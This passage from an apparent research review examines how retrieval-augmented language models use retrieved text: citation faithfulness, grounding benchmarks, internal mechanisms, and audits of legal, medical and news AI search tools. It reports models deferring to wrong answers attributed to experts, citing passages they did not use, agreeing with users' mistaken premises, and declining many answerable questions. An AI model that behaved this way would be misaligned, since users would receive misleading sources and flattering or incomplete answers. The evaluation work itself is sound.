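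Labels that identify a source can change a model's answer even when the text provides no evidence. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.4, first answered multiple-choice questions correctly and were then given a wrong answer attributed to a source. They switched to it 41.1% of the time when the source was an expert and 12.5% when it was a majority of people. Giving experts more weight is reasonable if the label is accurate, but a retrieved page shouldn't get that weight just because it describes its author as an expert. A system can avoid relying on such descriptions by keeping its own records of where each document came from.

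Training can reduce both errors, but it can also reduce one while increasing the other. Meditron3-8B did better than its base model with both correct and incorrect pages. A second medical model, built by further training of Qwen2.5 7B, relied more on the page whether or not it was correct. It scored 87.6% with correct pages, up from 76.7% for its base model, but 41.5% with incorrect pages, down from 54.7%.

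Training a model to search may have a similar effect. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, false passages misled four search agents trained by reinforcement learning about 38% of the time, even when the prompt allowed the agents to rely on their own knowledge. The rate was about 25% for four ordinary open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the underlying models differ. But search results are usually accurate, so rewarding an agent for finding answers in them gives it little incentive to learn when to reject a passage.

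## Whether answers rest on the retrieved text

When a researcher plants a false statement in a passage and a model repeats it, the answer almost certainly came from the passage. But real passages are usually true and often agree with what the model learned in training. When they do, a correct answer could have come from either, and a citation next to the answer doesn't show which.

### Truth, support and use

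An answer can be true, supported by the retrieved text, or produced using that text, and any of these can hold without the others. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The table extends their example.

| Retrieved passage | What the model does | True | Supported | Used |
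|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | Takes "Berlin" from the passage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The capital of Germany is Berlin" | Answers "Berlin" from its weights, then cites the passage | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich" | Takes "Munich" from the passage | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Berlin has the best nightlife" | Would have said "Bonn", but the mention of Berlin changes its answer | Yes | No | Yes |
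| "Berlin has the best nightlife" | Answers "Berlin" from its weights, then cites the passage | Yes | No | No |

Faithfulness requires both support and use, so "Munich" is a faithful answer here even though it is false. Wallat and colleagues likewise call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They point out that earlier papers often use "faithfulness" to mean support alone. A high faithfulness score from an evaluation tool may therefore measure only support.

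The causal condition is hard to apply when the model can produce the answer without retrieval. Suppose a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 90% without the passage and 99% with it. The passage had an effect, but the model would have answered "Berlin" anyway.

Someone who can read the cited passage mostly needs to know whether it supports the answer. Whether the model actually used the passage matters more when the stored documents change. If a company replaces its refund policy, a model that was answering from its weights may keep giving the old answer, even though all its citations were correct the day before. Wallat and colleagues argue that use also matters in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may not be able to check support easily.

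### How graders measure support

A grader splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the passages. The grader can be a person, a language model, or a smaller classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another. If the answer includes citations, two more measures are available:

$$\text{citation precision}=\frac{\text{citations whose passage supports the claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

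$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{\text{claims with a correct citation}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Suppose a user asks "Can I eat the paella?" and the search returns three passages. Passage 1 is the March message about the bad reaction to prawns. Passage 2 is the July message, in which an allergist cleared prawns and forbade only crab. Passage 3 is an old chat about cooking rice. The assistant's answer makes four claims.

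| Claim | Passages cited | Passages that support it |
|---|---|---|
| You had a bad reaction to prawns | 1 | 1 |
| An allergist has since cleared prawns | 2, 3 | 2 |
| You still have to avoid crab | None | 2 |
| Paella doesn't usually contain crab | None | None |

Two of the three citations are correct, so citation precision is 67%. Two of the four claims have a correct citation, so citation recall is 50%. If the grader ignores citations and checks only whether any passage supports each claim, the score is 75%, because three of the four claims are supported. The claim about paella is reasonable general knowledge, but it lowers two of the three scores because nothing in the store supports it.

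These measures give every claim the same weight. Wallat and colleagues quote a model's answer to the question of how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to "three months", the information the user wanted. If all three cited documents are about the novel, precision is 100%. Splitting an answer into claims is also difficult, as in this example, because a cited word such as "novel" isn't a claim until the grader works out what it refers to.

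### RAGTruth and FACTS Grounding

Early work relied on people to find unsupported statements. *RAGTruth* (2024) is a collection of nearly 18,000 responses in which annotators marked the exact words that the supplied text didn't support. According to *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on detecting such errors, the responses came from six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered questions, summarised documents and turned structured data into prose. *RAGTruth* also reports that a fairly small model trained on the annotations found errors about as well as methods that prompted GPT-4.

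Automatic graders of that period missed many faulty responses. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) compared several graders on RAGTruth. RAGAS, a widely used tool that has a language model check an answer claim by claim, caught 63% of the faulty responses by Llama 2 7B. Judging from its other published scores, about 30% of the responses it flagged were not faulty.

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests newer models on longer documents. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that requires a long response. Judge models first disqualify responses that don't fulfil the request, which stops a model from scoring well with safe but useless replies. They then check whether the document supports the entire response. Google DeepMind (2024) lists the original judges as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini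 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, whose scores were averaged to give the final score.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 15 models with improved judges. It also tested the models closed-book on difficult questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of successful responses for six of the models, with a margin of error of about two to three points.

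| Model | Grounded in the document | Closed-book facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

A model that knows more facts isn't necessarily better at staying within a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book facts but 5 points lower on grounding. This may be because a model with more knowledge adds more of it to its answers, and the grounding test counts those additions as errors even when they are true. According to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter about AI benchmarks, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test in March 2026 with 76.17%.

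One unsupported claim is enough to fail a response, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that 26% of claims lack support. If each response makes 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 98.5% chance of being supported, about 74% of responses will pass. Some responses also fail because they didn't fulfil the request.

The judges make mistakes too. Models tend to accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, and averaging several judges is meant to reduce this bias. For a related test with images, Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators. It caught 78% of the responses that contained a contradiction, but only 63% of the responses it flagged had one. Checking text against a document is probably easier than checking it against an image, so judges may make fewer errors in the grounding test.

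### Right answers with incomplete evidence

FACTS Grounding gives the model the document, whereas a RAG system has to find it. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate search errors from the model's errors. They used 609 news articles, with questions that each require two to four facts from different articles. The model had to answer each question and list the numbers of all the lines its answer was based on.

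In one condition, the model received every article that contained a needed fact, plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. In the other, it received the ten top-ranked chunks, each 256 tokens long, from a vector search over all 609 articles. The researchers asked three commercial models 50 questions each and three open-weight models 200 each. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Articles supplied: right answer | Articles supplied: right answer and all the evidence | Ten chunks from search: right answer |
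|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 28 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 8 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 28 | 44 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.5 | 30 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54 | 2 | 41.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 48.2 | 5.5 | 28.5 |

The commercial models scored 26 to 34 points lower when the system had to find the evidence itself. Over the full set of 2,255 questions, the top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but every needed fact for only 19%. Measuring recall by the first figure alone would make the search seem to work well.

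Retrieval errors account for only part of the drop in accuracy, because a model that reads ten fragments also loses the articles around them. With 200 chunks, the search found all the facts for 90% of the 50 questions, and the commercial models still scored 8 to 12 points lower than with whole articles. That is a difference of only four to six answers, but two of the three open-weight models showed a larger gap on 200 questions.

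A second experiment makes a fairer comparison. Banerjee and colleagues grouped each scientific paper they tested with ten others, then gave the model either all 11 papers or only the results of searching those 11. On questions the papers could answer, five commercial models scored 5 to 13 points higher with the full papers than with the best search method. The models declined to answer 24% to 40% of these questions with the plain search, compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers. Over the whole test, the two methods scored about the same because a quarter of the questions had no answer, and declining was correct for those.

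Models also answered correctly much more often than they both answered correctly and gave all the right evidence. Banerjee and colleagues describe the gap as 40 to 60 points, but with the articles supplied it ranged from 43 points for Nemotron to 74 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model gets credit for evidence only if it cites every line that the annotators marked. It gets none if it cites two of three marked lines, or if it cites another article that reports the same fact. The gap therefore doesn't measure how many answers the text failed to support.

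In an early version of the experiment with scientific papers, about 44% of the citations in one setup pointed to titles or abstracts. Abstracts often restate the answer, but the annotators had marked only passages in the body of each paper, so these citations counted as wrong. After the researchers told models not to cite titles and abstracts, the evidence scores in that setup rose by 4 to 15 points.

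The evidence scores for the news search can't be compared with those for supplied articles. With only four chunks, GPT-5 was credited with the right answer and all the evidence for 34% of the questions, although the search had returned every needed fact for only 14%. The grader probably didn't require the model to cite facts the search missed, because they had no line numbers in the prompt.

Asking for citations can also change the answers. With the articles supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 68% to 82% when it had to cite lines as well as answer, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 75% to 54%. Searching for lines to cite may prompt a strong model to read more carefully, while a weaker one may have trouble answering and citing at once.

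A model may also leave out a citation because it didn't need that sentence to answer. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues hid two sentences in a long book. One said that a character named Stuart was vegan, and the other said that brandade is a dish made with salted cod. They then asked which character couldn't eat brandade. On questions of this kind, GPT-4o cited the sentence about the character 71% of the time and the sentence about the food only 21% of the time. It probably already knew what brandade was. If so, its citations correctly showed where the answer came from, but the grader counted them as incomplete evidence. GPT-5 cited each sentence more than 95% of the time, which is more helpful to a reader but doesn't show that GPT-5 needed both.

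### Citations that come after the answer

A model can also make the opposite error and cite a passage it didn't use. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The model produces an answer from its weights, then looks for a passage that seems to support it. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then running a separate search for sources to attach. The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to write answers and citations together.

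Command R+ first answered real Google questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. The phrase alone was not evidence for anything, so it didn't justify citing the altered passage. They asked the question again and checked whether the model cited that passage for the phrase.

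| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage it had not cited before | 57% |
| A passage it had cited for something else | 55% |

These rates appear to cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase came up again in the new answer.

Command R+ evidently chose some of its citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but the experiment doesn't show this. That figure is for passages altered to attract a citation, and a relevant passage may have supported part of the answer even before the change. The 12% for random passages is better evidence of careless citation. Matching words also doesn't prove that the answer came from the model's weights, because the model could have read the answer in one passage and then cited another with the same phrase.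 The prompt may have encouraged this by having the model write its answer first without citations and then again with them.

A more direct test is to change the fact in the cited passage. If the passage is changed to give Munich as the capital and the model answers "Munich", the passage can determine the answer. If the model still answers "Berlin" and cites the altered passage, the citation is wrong, and the model probably didn't depend on the original passage either. Wallat and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it.

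The experiments on knowledge conflicts come close to testing whether answers rest on the retrieved text. In one, GPT-5.6 usually rejected an altered statement on trivia questions it could already answer. For such questions, a correct citation is weak evidence that the model used the passage. But rejecting a false passage doesn't show that the model ignored the true one, since it may have read both and noticed that one was wrong. Removing the passage and asking again gives more evidence. If the model can no longer answer, it needed the passage, as one would expect for a private fact such as the prawn allergy.

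### Copying heads and stored knowledge

Researchers can test whether a passage affects the answer by changing the prompt. If they have access to the model's internal calculations, they can also study how the passage affects it. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which is updated at each layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and holds much of what the model learned in training. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final hidden state.

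Sun and colleagues propose that unsupported statements arise when the heads that copy from the context contribute too little and the feed-forward blocks contribute too much. They measured each contribution with a score. For the context score, they took the tenth of the retrieved tokens that a head paid most attention to, averaged their final hidden states into a vector e, and compared it with the final hidden state x at the position where the model was writing:

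$$E=\frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

This is the cosine similarity that many search systems use, and it is high when the model's writing resembles what the head was reading. For the knowledge score, they worked out which next token the model would predict just before and just after a feed-forward block, and measured how much the two sets of probabilities, q, differed:

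$$P=\text{JSD}\big(q_{\text{before}}\,\Vert\,q_{\text{after}}\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero if the block leaves the prediction unchanged. The method flags a response when P is high in certain late feed-forward blocks and E is low in certain copying heads.

Much of the evidence is correlational. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on the RAGTruth responses without errors than on those with errors. Late feed-forward blocks had higher knowledge scores on the responses with errors. The copying heads had often attended to the right text, but the model lost the information later.

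Sun and colleagues also added noise to the copying heads and strengthened the late feed-forward blocks, which made accurate responses less probable. The same changes to other heads and blocks had much less effect. This is causal evidence that accurate responses depend on these components, but not that the components caused the errors in RAGTruth. A second intervention comes closer to showing that. When a response looked likely to contain errors, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward blocks, and GPT-4o judged the resulting responses more truthful overall. They tested this second intervention on Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

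The method detected errors in Llama 2 7B's responses only slightly better than RAGAS did. Given one response with an error and one without, it ranked the faulty one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for RAGAS and 50% for guessing.

### How irrelevant text gets into the calculation

The distractor experiments showed that irrelevant passages can lower accuracy without suggesting a wrong answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced how this happens in five open models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their running example, they put another sentence before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the score for "Berlin".

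| Sentence added before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function. If the other words' scores stay the same, a fall of 1.1 in the score for "Berlin" cuts its odds to about a third, and a fall of 2.3 cuts them to about a tenth. In this example, a sentence about computer simulations lowered those odds nearly as much as a false statement about the capital did.

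The hidden state for "Germany" still carried the same associations after the irrelevant sentence was added, and heads that select words of the right kind were mostly unaffected by the words about computers. "Berlin" lost support because of other heads, which Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads. These heads normally attend largely to the question and help to produce "Berlin", but the irrelevant sentence diverts some of their attention from the question. They also add some support for words related to computers, but "Berlin" loses support mainly because they contribute less from the question.

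The researchers tested this explanation by blocking about ten of these heads, or 1% of the total, from attending to the irrelevant text. They chose the heads using simple factual questions, then blocked the same heads on four other sets of questions in every model except GPT-2 XL. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. For example, if distractors had lowered accuracy from 70% to 50%, blocking the heads would raise it to about 61%. Blocking twenty heads recovered only 31%, because some of the additional heads also attend to useful text.

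A larger intervention recovered 97.6% of the loss. The researchers ran the model without the distractors, saved the hidden state at the last position in one layer, and inserted it into the run with distractors. This is good evidence that most of the damage passes through that state. But it isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who can remove the distractors could use the prompt without them. Blocking ten heads doesn't require a run without distractors, but it still requires knowing which text is irrelevant, and a RAG system usually doesn't have that information.

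### A part of the hidden state that carries context

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, found a small part of the hidden state that affects whether a model follows its context. To predict a word, a model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix that gives each word in its vocabulary a score. Some directions in the hidden state have almost no effect on those scores. The researchers call the 5% of directions with the least effect the dark space, which was 205 of 4,096 directions in the models they altered.

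They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B with passages that contained a false answer, such as one naming Gyanendra of Nepal as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. They counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer than to the answer it had given without the passage. They then shuffled the dark part of the hidden states among the prompt's tokens in four of the model's layers. Because shuffling can damage a model in general, they also shuffled other directions as a control, choosing enough of them to do equal damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

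| Model and test | Unaltered | Dark part shuffled | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, follows the passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, follows the passage (ConflictQA) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, facts about cities, no passage | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, follows the passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, follows the passage (ConflictQA) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
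| Llama 3.1 8B, facts about cities, no passage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the dark part greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's use of the passage but barely affected its memory. Shuffling only 128 directions lowered the NQ-Swap figure to 0.37. Strengthening the dark part made both models follow the passage more often, at least when the increase was moderate. These are causal results, because the researchers changed the hidden state and kept the prompt the same.

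Shuffling made the passage's answer less probable, and it made the remembered answer and an arbitrary wrong answer more probable by nearly the same amount, so it didn't specifically turn the model back to its own knowledge. The dark space therefore seems to help the model use the passage, but it doesn't switch the model between the passage and its own knowledge.

Kuleshova and colleagues also built a detector that combines the size of the dark part with the knowledge score from Sun and colleagues. On RAGTruth's question-answering responses, it ranked a faulty response as more suspicious than a sound one 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. On news summaries, it did so 58% to 66% of the time. The detector is too unreliable to be the only basis for trusting an answer, and it would also rate an answer that faithfully repeats a false passage as sound.

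It is uncertain how far these mechanisms carry over to commercial models. The interventions used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and most of the prompts were short. The same dark-space intervention had a much weaker effect on Llama 3.1 8B than on Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size. Kukreja and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward blocks for each token. Reasoning models may complicate matters further, because a passage can influence the answer only through the written reasoning. Outside researchers can't inspect or alter the hidden states of closed models, so they still have to test those models by changing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes.

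## Audits of deployed search, legal and medical assistants

People outside the company that runs a commercial assistant can rarely change the passages its model receives to see whether the answer changes. They can still audit the assistant by asking it many questions, reading the answers, opening the links and grading the results.

Audits test deployed products with their own document stores and search. Auditors grade whole answers, including claims that the question didn't ask for, whereas in most of the experiments above, researchers chose the passages and looked for a short answer, such as a name. But auditors usually can't see which text the search returned or run the same model without it. This makes it hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from the search, the model or the source, and a high error rate doesn't show that retrieval made the product worse. Companies also update their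 products often, so an audit may describe a version that no longer exists.

### Commercial legal research tools

Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and legal publishers have promoted retrieval as the remedy. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

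In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in spring 2024 by putting 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that searches only guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. They also asked GPT-4 the same questions closed-book. They preregistered the questions, recording them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later drop the ones that the tools answered well.

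Eighty questions, some from bar exam practice, covered general legal research. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

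The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The table shows how they would label answers about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
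| No | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |

This definition of hallucination covers more than invented cases, and it differs from unfaithfulness to the retrieved text. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI gave "undue burden" as the standard courts use to judge abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overturned that standard in 2022. The answer relied on a real case that described the old standard. It counts as hallucinated because the law had changed, even though the retrieved text may have supported it.

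The last column of the next table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on about 43% of the questions, more than any of the legal products. Ask Practical Law AI did better than GPT-4 mainly by declining to answer, which is safer than misstating the law but leaves the lawyer to do the research. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable when it answered.

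The GPT-4 test is the closest these audits come to a closed-book control, but it probably overstates the benefit of retrieval. The prompt told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have led it to invent some. Westlaw's tool also appeared to run on GPT-4, but perhaps on a different version and certainly with different instructions. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's summary of the study, mentions earlier research in which general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Those rates are often compared with the 17%, but the questions were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of retrieval.

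Grading the answers took legal judgment. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the original labels, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with 85.4% of those labels. With 202 questions, each hallucination rate also has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points. The gap between the rates for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is probably too large for either grading disagreements or sampling error to explain.

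### Why the legal tools made mistakes

The three products list the documents they retrieved, but not the exact text the model received. Magesh and colleagues compared these documents with the answers to suggest likely causes for each hallucination. A hallucination can have more than one cause.

| Cause, as a share of each product's hallucinations | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
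| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply, for example because it was overruled | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw came mostly from how they used their sources. Reasoning errors contributed to hallucinations on about 5% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw, while missed sources contributed on about 8% and 7%. Missed sources contributed to a much smaller share of Westlaw's hallucinations partly because Westlaw made so many other errors.

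Westlaw also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to say something false. About 21% of Lexis+ AI's complete answers contained a hallucination. At the same error rate per word, about 31% would have contained one if its answers had been as long as Westlaw's. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length explains less than half of the gap.

In one search failure, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. The researchers suspect that the embedding search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. A better system would have reported that it found no such judge.

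In a reasoning error, Westlaw retrieved the right case but attributed the defendant's position to the court. It reported that the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage describes an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant.

Westlaw also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers think the product may add citations after writing the answer and leave out any case that its database marks as bad law. If so, the lawyer sees the false statement without the citation that would have shown that the case was overruled.

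### What the publishers objected to

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw's main research tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics thought it unfair to compare Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes. The Stanford researchers replied that they had asked Thomson Reuters for access to the Westlaw tool three times and the company had refused. Thomson Reuters then gave them access. The criticism was reasonable, but the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI when the researchers tested it.

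Thomson Reuters also disputed the new result. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company said its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it". Leaving out incomplete answers would raise Westlaw's accuracy in the Stanford test only to 56%. Customers may well ask easier questions, and the company may have graded answers less strictly. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their figures as the error rate in ordinary use. Their results show that retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations, but lawyers can't use them to predict how often their own searches will go wrong.

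LexisNexis objected to the definition. Its promise concerned linked citations, which it said lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues answer that a tool could keep that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, the company later began to promise fewer hallucinations instead of none. By then, at least one lawyer had quoted the original claim to a court as a defence, and the court fined that lawyer $3,500.

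LexisNexis also said that it had upgraded its retrieval system in late April 2024, just after the tests. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the products it tested are now old.

### Newer legal tests

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, the study closest to a repeat, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer Westlaw and Lexis+ AI features that compare the laws of all 50 US states. They used 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments. The answer key came from a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. They also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped to build. STARA keeps the structure of the legal code and adds definitions and cross-references to each provision.

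| System | Answers that were correct | "Yes" answers that were correct | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best ordinary RAG system from an earlier test | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw answered "yes" too often, and Lexis+ AI did so too rarely. Based on the published error counts, the correct answer appears to have been "no" for roughly 60% of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have been about as accurate as either product. Many of Westlaw's errors came from hard distractors, which are passages that seem relevant but don't answer the question. On the food stamp question, for example, it treated laws about deducting child support as if they covered food stamps. Lexis+ AI was inconsistent, changing 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time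 instead of all 50.

The conditions were not equal. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it, though a customer would face the same limit. STARA took about 50 minutes to survey all the states on one question, while the publishers advertise surveys in minutes.

The answer key also had gaps. Of the 181 "yes" answers from STARA that the key marked as wrong, 135 correctly identified provisions that the government attorneys had missed. Correcting for this raises STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not check all of the commercial tools' answers in the same way, so the fair comparison uses STARA's uncorrected 83%. In a sample of disputed answers, Westlaw was right in 5 of 47 cases and Lexis+ AI in 3 of 8.

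These results don't show whether the publishers' products have improved since 2024. Westlaw's 58% is higher than its earlier 42%, but it measures yes/no answers from a different feature, and random guessing would score 50%.

Other products have done better on ordinary research questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialised legal tools, ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers working without generative AI on 200 questions from US law firms. The legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate, but the legal tools scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The lawyers tended to write shorter answers, which lost marks when they left out part of the reference answer.

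Vals AI's legal research benchmark tested Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, but not the market leaders, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication, so companies that expect a poor result can stay out. The test is therefore a weak guide to the whole market, but it is still good evidence that a general assistant with web search can match some specialised tools on accuracy.

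*From Process to Evidence* (2026) concludes that legal evaluations appear slowly, measure different tasks and describe products at a single point in time. Newer models are not reliably better. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.1 produced hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. The same paper cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the tracker, because the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly is unknown. Afane and colleagues note that most reported cases involved consumer chatbots. But in October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

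### Medical answers and their sources

The best-known audit of medical citations is SourceCheckup, published in 2025. It splits a model's answer into statements, downloads the pages that the answer cites, and uses a language model to judge whether those pages support each statement. The audit covered seven models and 800 medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited pages did not support about 30% of the statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The language model's judgments matched the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time.

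Those two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each answer made five statements, and each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of answers would be fully supported, but a little over half were.

SourceCheckup's 30% isn't comparable with the legal hallucination rates because it counts unsupported statements even when they are true. The legal rates also count false statements and leave out correct claims that have no citation.

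*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) recommends checking whether a medical citation's source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. SourceCheckup mainly tests the first two. A page about healthy adults might fully support a statement about a drug and still be a poor source for someone who is pregnant. The article also mentions an audit of five medical chatbots. The audit used prompts designed to provoke errors, so its rates are a poor guide to routine use.

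None of this shows whether a search assistant helps clinicians. A doctor may notice a bad citation and ignore it, or trust a confidently worded answer and miss the error. Testing whether the assistant helps would require a trial in which clinicians handle the same cases with and without it, ideally with a third group using the same model with search turned off.

### News and web search

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. Its researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked every tool for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

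Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the AI search tools it tested answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers, and never declined to answer. Grok 3 cited links that led to error pages in 154 of its 200 answers. Paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often.

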